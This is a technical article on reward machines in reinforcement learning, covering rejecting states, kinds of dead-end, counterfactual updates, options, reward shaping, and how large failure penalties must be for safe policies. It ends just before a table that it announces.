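# Avoiding dead-ends and unsafe states in reinforcement learning with reward machines and other task automata

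## Reward machines, dead-ends and options

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks a learning agent's progress through a task and gives reward based on that progress. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the formalism. Many tasks can fail irreversibly, as when a robot drops the only cup or drives down a staircase. A reward machine can record such a failure in a separate rejecting state. If the agent can earn no more reward once the machine is in that state, it has an incentive to avoid it. Whether the agent learns to do so, and how much damage it does while learning, depends on how the designer writes the machine and how the agent trains.

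### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and then receives the next state and a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The tasks that follow are episodic, meaning they consist of repeated trials. Each trial ends when the agent reaches a terminal state or uses up its steps, and the environment then resets.

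The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, p, r, \gamma \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s, a, s')$ gives the reward for that step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that neither function depends on anything that happened before the current step.

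The last element, $\gamma$, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the return

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step from now contributes $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ to the return, and one that arrives on the twentieth contributes about 0.14. Discounting therefore favours quick success, even when the only reward in the task is a 1 at the end.

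Q-learning is a common way to find a good policy. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step, it moves that estimate a fraction of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the next state $s'$ is terminal, there is no next action and the target is $r$ alone. To explore, the agent usually takes a random action some small share of the time. These random actions can cause accidents, so an agent can fail hundreds of times during training even if its final policy never fails.

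### Labels and label traces

The standard example in this literature is Toro Icarte and colleagues' small office, a grid of 9 by 12 cells. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. It picks up coffee by stepping on the coffee machine's cell and delivers it by stepping on the office's cell. Some cells hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The grid also has a mail room and four marked locations, A to D, for other tasks. In the coffee task, the agent must bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. It earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else.

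If the state is only the agent's position, the errand does not fit the Markov assumption, because the reward also depends on where the agent has been. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give an example history in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent starts at cell (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back, and then goes down twice, through (4,5) to the office at (4,4). The last step earns 1. If the agent instead walked straight down from (4,6), the same last step would earn 0, because the agent would have no coffee.

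However, the only parts of the history that affect the reward are whether the agent has visited the coffee machine and whether it has hit a decoration. The labelling function extracts this information by mapping each environment situation to a label, which is the set of named events, or propositions, that are true in it. At the coffee machine the label is {coffee}, and on an empty patch of floor it is the empty set, {}. In the 2018 definition the label depends on the state alone, while Parac and colleagues let it depend on the whole transition (the old state, the action and the new state). Under either definition, the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and when the episode ends. For example, if the list of propositions leaves out decorations, a system that reads only labels cannot detect that one has broken.

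The sequence of labels in an episode is its label trace. The successful history above gives the trace ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, sort traces by two signals that the agent receives along with each state, one for whether the episode has terminated and one for whether the agent has reached the goal:

- A goal trace has terminated with the goal reached.
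- A dead-end trace has terminated without it.
- An incomplete trace has not terminated. An agent that wanders about until its steps run out leaves one of these, since it has neither succeeded nor failed for good.

### The machine

A reward machine reads the labels one by one. In the form that Parac and colleagues give, it is a tuple $\langle U, P, \delta_u, \delta_r, u_0, u_A, u_R \rangle$. Its seven parts are:

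- the machine states, a finite set $U$;
- the propositions that can appear in a label, a set $P$;
- a function $\delta_u$ that takes a machine state and a label and returns the next machine state;
- a function $\delta_r$ that takes two machine states and returns the reward for moving from one to the other;
- three particular machine states: the initial state $u_0$, the accepting state $u_A$ and the rejecting state $u_R$.

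The accepting state means that the task is complete, and the rejecting state means that the agent can no longer complete it. Both are absorbing, so no label moves the machine out of either. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) make this explicit for subgoal automata, which are closely related to reward machines, in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*.

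The original definition of a reward machine had states, transitions and rewards, but no accepting or rejecting states. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) added a set of terminal states but did not divide them into success and failure. In its reward machine for the coffee task, delivering the coffee and breaking a decoration both lead to a terminal state, and only the reward for the transition differs. This is enough to compute rewards, but an explicit rejecting state also records why the episode ended, and a method that learns its machine from past episodes can use that information.

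Here is a four-state machine for the coffee errand. A condition such as "coffee and not decoration" is a logical formula, which a label satisfies if it contains coffee but not decoration.

| Machine state | What it records | Condition on the label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | no coffee yet | coffee and not decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | | decoration | $u_R$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | | anything else | $u_0$ | 0 |
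| $u_1$ | agent has coffee | office and not decoration | $u_A$ | 1 |
| $u_1$ | | decoration | $u_R$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | | anything else | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_A$ | coffee delivered | any label | $u_A$ | 0 |
| $u_R$ | decoration broken | any label | $u_R$ | 0 |

A trace's run through the machine starts in $u_0$ and takes one row lookup per label, so a trace of five labels visits six machine states, counting $u_0$.

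| Kind of trace | Labels | Machine states | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} | $u_0, u_0, u_1, u_1, u_1, u_A$ | 1 |
| Dead-end | {}, {coffee}, {}, {decoration} | $u_0, u_0, u_1, u_1, u_R$ | 0 |
| Incomplete | {}, {office}, {}, {coffee}, {} | $u_0, u_0, u_0, u_0, u_1, u_1$ | 0 |

In the incomplete trace, the agent visits the office before it has any coffee. No edge out of $u_0$ depends on the office, so the machine stays in $u_0$. In the dead-end trace, if the environment let the agent continue and it reached the office with its coffee, the machine would read {office} in $u_R$, stay there and give no reward.

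Parac and colleagues call a machine valid for a trace if it ends in $u_A$ on a goal trace, in $u_R$ on a dead-end trace, and in neither on an incomplete trace. The machine is valid for all three traces in the table. The rejecting state has two limits, however. The machine reads a label only after the agent has taken the step, so it does not prevent the agent from breaking a decoration. The dead-end trace also earns the same total reward as the incomplete one, so these rewards don't penalize reaching a dead-end any more than leaving the task unfinished. The next section covers penalties for failure.

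### Why the conditions must exclude one another

The first row needs "and not decoration" so that $\delta_u$ is a function. Without it, $u_0$ would have one edge to $u_1$ for coffee and another to $u_R$ for decoration. If the coffee machine's cell also contained a decoration, its label would be {coffee, decoration}, which satisfies both conditions. The machine would then have two next states, one from which the agent can still succeed and one from which it cannot.

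Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2020) prevent this by requiring that, for any two edges that leave the same state for different states, some proposition appears positively in one condition and negatively in the other. The table meets this requirement. Three propositions give eight possible labels. In $u_0$, the four labels that contain decoration lead to $u_R$, the two that contain coffee but not decoration lead to $u_1$, and the other two leave the machine in $u_0$. The counts are the same in $u_1$, with office in place of coffee.

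Under the rule, the designer must break the tie but may do so either way. In the table, failure takes priority. In the 2020 automaton of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, coffee takes priority. The edge to the rejecting state requires a decoration *and no coffee*, so an agent that smashes a decoration while picking up coffee can still earn the full reward. (Their automaton also has a direct edge from $u_0$ to $u_A$, for offices where the coffee machine and the delivery point share a cell.) In the original machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a decoration takes priority over coffee, but the office edge fires whatever else the label contains, so a decoration in the office's cell would not spoil the delivery. The 2020 version changed that edge to "office and not decoration".

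*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) states that decorations in the office never share a cell with anything else, so all of the machines give the same result on every trace the agent can produce there. Their results would differ in a building with a different floor plan. A designer who tests a machine only on the traces at hand can therefore easily miss that it allows a forbidden outcome.

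### The product state

The machine turns a reward that depends on history into one that does not, provided the agent takes the machine state into account. The pair $(s, u)$ of environment state and machine state is the product state, and the agent learns its policy on these pairs. When it takes action $a$ in $(s,u)$, the environment moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The labelling function turns $s'$ into a label $L(s')$, and the machine moves to $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s'))$. In symbols,

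$$p'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the reward is $\delta_r(u, u')$. Nothing from before the present step appears in either expression. The pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process, and Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected return in it as in the original task with the machine attached. Q-learning and its relatives apply unchanged, with $(s,u)$ in the place of $s$.

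The machine state explains why the two identical last steps earn different rewards. Moving down from cell (4,5) earns 1 if the machine is in $u_1$ and 0 if it is in $u_0$. The cell paired with $u_1$ and the cell paired with $u_0$ are different product states, so the agent can learn a different action for each. With 108 cells and 4 machine states, there are only 432 product states at most. The agent could instead condition its policy on the whole label trace, but the number of possible traces grows with every step.

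A finite machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. It can track "break at most three decorations" by having a separate state for each number broken so far. "Deliver as many coffees as you picked up", with no upper bound, would take infinitely many states, so a finite machine can't represent it. Most safety rules of the form "never let this happen" need only one extra state, the rejecting one.

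### Three things called a dead-end

Papers in this area use "dead-end" for three different things, which are easy to confuse because they mostly coincide in the office errand.

Often "dead-end" refers to a forbidden event that has occurred. In the office papers, breaking a decoration ends the episode, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call the terminal state where this happens a dead-end. The trace of such an episode is a dead-end trace. The event is different from an unsafe state, which is an environment state that the designer forbids, such as a cell with a decoration on it. Entering an unsafe state leads to rejection only if the labelling function outputs a label for it *and* the machine has an edge for that label. Without the decoration rows in the table above, the agent could break every decoration and still reach $u_A$.

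"Dead-end" can also refer to a machine state from which no path of edges leads to acceptance. The rejecting state is one by construction, but a machine can contain others that nobody has marked. In the original coffee machine, for example, the failure state is an ordinary state, and it is a dead-end because its only edge leads back to itself with a reward of 0. All such states can be found without an agent or an environment by following the edges backwards from the accepting state. Any state that this search misses is a dead-end of the machine. A state that the search reaches may still offer no way to complete the task, because the labels along its path to acceptance may never occur in the environment.

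That leaves the environment dead-end, a situation in the world from which the agent cannot reach the goal. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) define a state $s$ as a dead-end if $P^*(s) = 0$, where $P^*(s)$ is the highest probability of ever reaching the goal from $s$ under any policy. The definition does not refer to events or labels. Suppose the office had a storeroom whose door locks behind whoever enters, with the coffee machine outside. An agent that walks in without coffee can never finish the errand. But it has broken nothing, its label is {}, and the machine remains in $u_0$, from which the table still shows a path to $u_A$. The same storeroom could be harmless to an agent that already has coffee, if the delivery point is inside. So for a task with a reward machine, whether the agent is in a dead-end depends on the product state and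 cannot be determined from a map of the building alone.

Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use a somewhat narrower definition. A state is a dead-end if every trajectory from it reaches an undesired terminal state, with probability 1, in a finite number of steps. The storeroom would not count, because the agent could pace about in there forever, unless running out of time were itself an undesired terminal state. Fatemi and colleagues assume that the agent receives a signal on entering an undesired terminal state, but they do not assume one for dead-ends, which may occur many steps earlier. The signal may therefore come long after the mistake. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies the idea to patients. It defines a dead-end as a state from which a negative outcome will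 follow regardless of future treatment, and formally distinguishes that state from the outcome.

Kolobov and colleagues distinguish between avoidable and unavoidable dead-ends. Dead-ends are avoidable if at least one policy reaches the goal from the starting state with certainty. The decorations in the office are avoidable because the agent always moves in the direction it intends. Dead-ends are unavoidable if every policy carries some risk of ending up in one, as in their example of an attempt on Mount Everest. If the office floor were slippery and the only corridor ran between two decorations, no policy could guarantee success. The designer would then have to set a penalty for failure or have the agent maximise its chance of reaching the goal.

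At each step, the original learning algorithm for reward machines, by Toro Icarte and colleagues, checks for an environment dead-end separately from the machine's own transition. If it finds one, it ends the episode and counts no future reward in the update. This works when the environment signals its dead-ends. In the storeroom, no event marks the moment of failure, so the agent would need another way to detect it.

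### Options and curricula

An option is a sub-policy with rules for where it may start and when it stops. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$: the set $I$ of states where the agent may start the option, the policy $\pi$ that it follows while the option runs, and a function $\beta$ that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever a door is present, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. A single action is the special case of an option that always stops after one step. An agent with options can make decisions at a coarser scale, because it picks an option, follows it until it stops, and then picks another. A reward machine suggests natural places to divide a task into options. Furelos-Blanco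 and colleagues (2019) attach an option to each machine state, and the option runs until the label satisfies an edge leading to a different state. In $u_0$, the option stops when the agent gets coffee or breaks a decoration, because both events are edges out of $u_0$. The rewards in training therefore have to distinguish stopping with success from stopping with failure.

A curriculum is a rule that decides which task or environment layout the agent trains on next. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with Quick Chess, a series of games that introduces children to chess. The first game has only pawns on a five-by-five board, the second adds the king, and the last is chess itself. The paper represents a curriculum as a directed graph without cycles, where an edge from one node to another means that the agent should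 train on the first before the second, and all paths end at the target task. A designer can fix the graph in advance, or a program can extend it during training in response to the agent's progress. The order is useful because the agent can transfer what it learned in one task to the next, for instance by starting the new task with the $Q$ values from the old one. For the office errand, a curriculum might begin with the coffee machine right next to the office and move the two apart as the agent improves. It might also begin with no decorations and add them later, which makes early success easier but can teach the agent a route through the cells where the decorations will stand. Narvekar and colleagues describe two ways to compare such an agent with one trained from scratch: one ignores the time spent on the easier tasks, and the other counts it. Where failures during training do damage, leaving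 out what the agent broke in the easier tasks would make the curriculum look safer than it was.

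## The office errand with a hand-written machine

The first experiments with reward machines used the small office from the coffee errand, and the designers wrote every machine by hand. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the agent four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol the locations A to D. All four forbid breaking a decoration. The agent knows the machine, so it can look up where each label leads and what reward each transition gives. It doesn't know the floor plan, so it has to find the coffee machine and the decorations by walking into them.

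These machines have no rejecting state, so what the agent learns from a failure depends on the version. In the 2018 machine, the state after a broken decoration is not terminal, so the agent continues unless the environment ends the episode. The Q-learning target for the step that broke the decoration then includes the discounted value of the best next action, which is correct only once the agent has learned that no further reward is possible. In the 2020 version, that state is terminal, so the target is just the reward, which is 0. Only the reward of 1 for a delivery distinguishes a good ending from a bad one, which causes problems for two of the methods below.

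### Three ways to learn from one machine

The baseline is ordinary Q-learning on product states. After each step, the agent moves $Q(s,u,a)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards its target, so it updates the estimate only for the machine state it was in.

Toro Icarte and colleagues get more out of each step with counterfactual updates. Once the agent has moved from $s$ to $s'$, it knows the label, so it can also look up what the machine would have done with that label in any other state. It then makes one update for every non-terminal machine state $\bar u$, each with its own next state $\bar u'$ and reward $\bar r$:

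$$Q(s,\bar u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,\bar u,a) + \alpha \left[ \bar r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',\bar u',a') - Q(s,\bar u,a) \right]$$

If $\bar u'$ is terminal, the target is again $\bar r$ alone. The version in the 2018 paper, called Q-learning for reward machines, keeps a separate $Q$ function for each machine state. The version in the 2020 paper keeps a single function that takes the machine state as an input. If the agent stores its estimates in a table, the two versions make identical updates.

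Suppose the agent walks into the office without coffee. The baseline learns only that entering the office does not get it coffee. The counterfactual update for $u_1$, the state in which the agent has coffee, also records that the same step would have earned a reward of 1. Similarly, if the agent breaks a decoration on its way to the coffee machine, the update for $u_1$ records that this step is also fatal when the agent has coffee. Under the baseline, the agent would have to break the decoration again while carrying coffee to learn this. When the agent trains on all four tasks, a single accident updates the estimates for all of them.

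The option-based method learns one option for each pair of machine states $\langle u, u_t \rangle$ that an edge connects. (The 2020 paper abbreviates it to HRM, for hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines.) The option can start anywhere as long as the machine is in $u$, and it stops when the machine leaves $u$ or the environment reaches a terminal state. Its purpose is to bring the machine to $u_t$. For an option with $u_t \neq u$, the reward in training is the machine's own reward $r$ plus an extra term for how the machine leaves $u$:

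$$r_{u,u_t} = \begin{cases} r + r^+ & \text{if the machine moves to } u_t \\ r + r^- & \text{if the machine moves to some other state} \\ r & \text{if the machine stays in } u \end{cases}$$

An option receives the bonus $r^+$ for taking its intended edge and the penalty $r^-$ for any other exit. The option that fetches coffee, for example, receives the penalty if the agent breaks a decoration. All options learn from every step, as with counterfactual updates. A high-level policy chooses which option to run next. When an option stops after $k$ steps, the agent moves its estimate for that choice towards the discounted reward collected during those steps plus $\gamma^k$ times the value of the best option in the new machine state. The high-level policy learns only from the machine's own reward, without the bonus or the penalty.

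In the office, Toro Icarte and colleagues set $r^+ = 1$ and $r^- = 0$, so an option that broke a decoration missed the bonus but received no penalty. They also left out any option meant to reach a "bad" terminal state. Those states aren't marked as bad in the machine, so the designers had to supply that knowledge. Leaving out these options prevents the high-level policy from choosing to break a decoration, but the coffee option can still break one along the way.

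Illanes, Yan and colleagues took the pruning further in *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the agent pre-trained options and, in each machine state, let it choose only those that could advance the machine. On new office tasks, the agent found good policies in very few steps. However, they generated their machines from plans, and in such a machine only planned labels change the state. The machine therefore does not record when the agent breaks a decoration, even though the agent must not step on one.

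### What the agent learned, and what it broke

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the two methods that learn directly on product states converge to an optimal policy when the agent stores its estimates in a table. The standard proof for Q-learning applies to counterfactual updates because the environment's transition probabilities don't depend on the machine state, so each counterfactual experience has the same distribution as a real one from that product state.

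The guarantee holds in the limit, so it applies to the policy at the end of training. It requires the agent to try every action in every product state infinitely often, which means the agent must keep stepping onto decorations throughout training.

The option-based method has no such guarantee, because each option is trained to finish as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 9 from the office, while another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. The coffee option's bonus is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ at the nearer machine and $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ at the farther one, so the option learns to go to the nearer one. But the whole errand takes 12 steps with the nearer machine, which is worth 0.31, and 9 steps with the farther one, which is worth 0.43. The high-level policy can't correct this, since it has only one option for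 fetching coffee. The option's training also leaves out the risk of the walk back, even if the nearer machine is at the end of a corridor full of decorations.

Toro Icarte and colleagues first compared these approaches in 2018, with 30 independent trials on the four office tasks. Agents using counterfactual updates soon learned optimal policies, option-based agents settled on worse ones, and Q-learning had not found an optimal policy by the end of training. In 2020 they ran 60 trials with the current form of the algorithms and got the same ranking. They also ran 60 trials on only the hardest task, in which the agent must deliver both coffee and mail. Counterfactual updates still did best, but with a smaller lead over the baseline. The table gives the average time per run.

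| Method | Updates per step | Guaranteed to become optimal (with a table) | Result in the office | Run time, one task / four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on product states | one | yes | slowest to learn | 2.5 s / 2.9 s |
| Counterfactual updates | one per machine state | yes | optimal on all four tasks | 11.9 s / 32.1 s |
| Options | one per option | no | fastest at first, then suboptimal | 16.1 s / 38.6 s |

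The shortsightedness of options also affected a harder task, in which a simulated cheetah-like robot runs back and forth between two points. With counterfactual updates, the robot learned to slow down before each turn and averaged 9 laps. With options, it ran at full speed to each point, overshot, and averaged about 6 laps. When the robot instead had to run through a series of points in one direction, options did best, because reaching each point quickly was close to the best overall plan.

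All of these results measure reward. In the 2018 experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues paused learning every 100 steps to test the agent, so accidents between tests don't appear in the results. The settings of the 2020 experiments also made accidents likely. Every estimate started at 2, above the best possible return of 1, so that the agent would try everything. An untried step onto a decoration therefore had a higher estimate than a certain delivery. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each accident halves the estimate for that step, from 2 to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, so the agent may need several accidents before it prefers another direction. The agent also took a random action 10% of the time. If it chooses evenly among the four directions, an agent standing beside a decoration has a 2.5% chance per step of breaking it through a random action, however good its estimates are.

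### Shaping can make failure look profitable

The agent earns nothing in the coffee errand until it completes the whole task, which makes early learning slow. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards. The form that Toro Icarte and colleagues use relies on a potential, a number $\Phi$ for each state, and changes the reward to

$$r' = r + \gamma \Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$$

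Adding rewards this way does not change which policies are optimal. The potential comes from the machine alone, treated as a small decision problem in which the agent chooses the next label. From $u_1$ the best label earns 1 at once, so $u_1$ has a value of 1. From $u_0$ the best label leads to $u_1$, so $u_0$ has a value of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Terminal states have a value of 0. The potential is *minus* this value. The table shows the resulting rewards, and its last column shows the rewards with the opposite sign for the potential.

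| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward | Shaped reward with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens, no coffee yet | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Agent gets coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing happens, agent has coffee | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Agent delivers coffee | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent breaks a decoration, no coffee yet | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Agent breaks a decoration, has coffee | 0 | 1 | −1 |

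With the published sign, breaking a decoration earns a reward of 0.9 or 1. With the opposite sign, it incurs a penalty of the same size. Neither version changes the optimal policy, because the added terms cancel over an episode. With the published sign, shaping adds exactly 0.9 to the return of every episode that starts in $u_0$ and reaches a terminal state. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step gets the 0.9 at once. An agent that wanders forever without coffee gets 0.09 per step, for a discounted total of $0.09 / (1 - 0.9) = 0.9$. An agent that delivers coffee on the tenth step gets $0.9 + 0.9^9 \approx 1.29$. Breaking a decoration is still worth as much as wandering and less than delivering coffee, as it was before shaping.

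The agent has to learn this, though. If its estimates started at 0, its first broken decoration would give it ten times as much reward as an uneventful step, and it would have reason to do it again. The initial value of 2 weakens the effect, because the estimates for untried actions are still higher than 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that they can't fix the problem by giving good and bad endings different potentials, since the theory requires the same potential for all terminal states. A lower potential for the bad ending would be a real penalty and could change the optimal policy.

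In the office environment, reward shaping helped both the baseline and counterfactual updates. It made the option-based method worse, though the reason is uncertain, and it did not help in the continuous environments.

### A rejecting state does not make a policy cautious

In the published version of the office, where the agent can avoid every decoration, a reward of 0 for failure is enough. Any route that delivers coffee has a positive return, and any route that ends on a decoration has a return of 0.

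This changes if the floor is slippery. Suppose an agent with coffee is one step away from a fork in the corridor. From the fork, a short route takes 5 steps but has a 20% chance that the agent slips onto a decoration. A long route takes 9 steps and is safe. From where the agent stands, delivery would come on the sixth step or the tenth, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the two routes are worth

$$0.8 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.472 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9^9 \approx 0.387$$

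The optimal policy takes the risky route and breaks a decoration one time in five. Adding a rejecting state to the machine doesn't change this, because the state only records the failure and gives a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent will accept any risk of failure below $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$ to save four steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit would be about 4%, and the agent would take the safe route. A designer who sets the discount factor to speed up learning therefore also sets how much risk the agent will accept.

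The direct remedy is a penalty $P$ on the edge to the rejecting state. If the slip happens on the third step after the fork, which is the agent's fourth step from its current position, the risky route is worth $0.472 - 0.2 \times 0.9^3 \times P$. This drops below 0.387 when $P$ is above about 0.58. In the option-based method, the penalty has to be in the machine's own reward, because the choice between options depends only on that reward. The term $r^-$ affects how the agent carries out an option.

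### How large the penalty must be

The designer could calculate 0.58 only because the example supplied the risk and the length of both routes. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works whatever the task rewards are. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. In their setting there is no discounting, unsafe states end the episode, and a policy that never finishes has an unboundedly negative return. They prove that every optimal policy is safe if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below

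$$\bar R_{\text{MIN}} = \min\left\{ R_{\text{MIN}},\; (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C} \right\}$$

Here $R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$ are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Any two policies have a largest difference, over all states, between their chances of ending safely. $C$ is the smallest of these largest differences over all pairs of policies, excluding pairs that are equally safe in every state. Without this exclusion, two safe routes to the same goal would make $C$ zero. Intuitively, $D$ limits how much reward the agent could gain or save by failing, and dividing by $C$ makes up for cases where a better policy lowers the risk only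 slightly.

In their simplest example, an ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and the agent can reach an unsafe state in one step or the goal in two. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the optimal policy is to enter it, for a return of −1 instead of the −2 for reaching the goal. The formula gives $(-1 - 0) \times 2/1 = -2$, and the goal does become the optimal choice when the reward for the unsafe state is below −2.

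Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, which is too strong. Suppose an office has no slips, each step gives a reward of −0.01, delivery gives a reward of 1 and the safe route takes 9 steps. The safe route is already optimal without any penalty, yet the formula gives a penalty of at least 9. $\bar R_{\text{MIN}}$ is better read as a worst-case penalty that is sufficient for every task than as the smallest penalty that works for a given one.

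An agent can't easily measure $D$ and $C$, so their practical algorithm tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. They tested it on a small grid with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's own 25% of the time. When they tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5, the agent learned unsafe policies if the penalty was small and took longer to learn if it was large. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. They then tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ended the episode. Two of the comparison methods, which limit total violations instead of penalising them in the reward, collected more reward but collided often, even with the limit set to zero. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less and still reached its goals. It was also very cautious,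 which Nangue Tasse and colleagues list as a limitation, since the method treats all unsafe states as equally bad.

With discounting, the penalty also depends on how long failure takes to arrive. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider irrecoverable states, from which every sequence of actions leads to a violation within at most $H$ steps. These are environment dead-ends in the narrower sense of Fatemi and colleagues. In a deterministic environment, the agent will always avoid them if each step after the violation costs more than

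$$\frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 0.37 per step if failure follows within 3 steps, which adds up to a single penalty of about 3.7. The single penalty rises to about 19 if failure can take 10 steps, and to about 72 if it can take 20. A designer may therefore need a much larger penalty for a machine that registers failures late than for one that registers them at once.

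Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, reach a similar conclusion for deterministic systems in general. If the time between entering an irrecoverable state and failing is bounded, some finite penalty is always large enough, and any larger penalty gives the same optimal policies. They advise using the smallest sufficient penalty, because very large ones can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

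They also show that penalties work poorly when the designer wants to allow some risk. In their example, the best policy within the permitted risk takes a dangerous action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes that action, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, the two choices are equally good, so every mixture of them is optimal, including some that are far too dangerous.

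### When the agent stops trying

Large penalties can make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose the long route in the slippery office is closed. The short route then has value $0.472 - 0.146P$, and standing still has value 0, so with a penalty above about 3.2, the optimal policy is to leave the coffee undelivered. The designer may want this for a robot near a staircase, but it means that a penalty can't be "as large as possible" if the task involves unavoidable risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that an agent that never finishes does unboundedly badly. The coffee errand doesn't meet that assumption because waiting carries no penalty.

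An agent can also get stuck when a good, safe policy exists. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with constrained policy optimisation, which maximises reward subject to a limit on the cost of violations. Lowering the limit has much the same effect as raising the penalty. As the limit fell, the agent failed less often but became more conservative, and at the lowest setting, 0.01, it learned not to move at all. The paper attributes this to the heavy penalties the agent met early on, before it had learned anything about the task. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty with no reward for success never completed the task under any random seed. Such agents have nothing to gain by acting, so the result is unsurprising, but it supports the paper's advice to keep the reward for success as the main signal.

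Even a small penalty can have this effect. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes MysteryPath, a task in which the agent falls if it steps off a path. Each step off the path cost 1/128, and an episode lasted at most 128 steps, so the total penalty could never exceed 1. The agent can avoid falling, so the best policy was the same with and without the penalty. Even so, success dropped to zero for every type of neural network in the experiment. The agents stopped falling and moved at random among known safe cells until time ran out. Adding a bonus for visiting new situations restored success to 55–60% for the two networks the paper reports on, about the same as without the penalty. In a different task, a matching penalty caused no collapse, because the agent had nowhere to stay without being penalized. In the coffee errand, the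 agent can stay in any empty cell without penalty.

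## Why forbidden outcomes make exploration harder

A forbidden outcome can slow learning even when it carries no penalty, because it ends attempts that might have succeeded. In their 2023 experiments, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured this effect by testing LHRM, a method that learns reward machines and policies together, on the same kind of grid with and without lava. LHRM can't learn its first machine for a task until the agent has completed the task a number of times, and at first the agent can only do so by chance.

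### The same rooms with and without lava

The experiments took place in CraftWorld, a grid of cells, some of which contain objects. On each step the agent moves forward or turns by 90 degrees, and it observes an object's proposition when it steps on the object's cell. Four of the seven simple tasks (BUCKET, LEATHER, PAPER and SUGAR) require one object and then another. The other three (BATTER, COMPASS and QUILL) require two objects in either order and then a third. As in the coffee errand, the agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and no other reward.

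The larger grid has 13 by 13 cells and four rooms connected by doors. In the version with lava, each room has one lava cell fixed at the intersection between its doors, and stepping on it ends the episode in failure. There are one or two objects of each type, in random positions. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ran each version five times, with a different set of 10 random layouts each time, and cut episodes off after 1,000 steps.

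Before LHRM has a machine for a simple task, the agent has no options, so it walks at random. Once the agent has collected 25 goal traces, LHRM learns the first machine from the 10 shortest. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to collect the 25 traces, in the four rooms and in a smaller grid of 7 by 7 cells.

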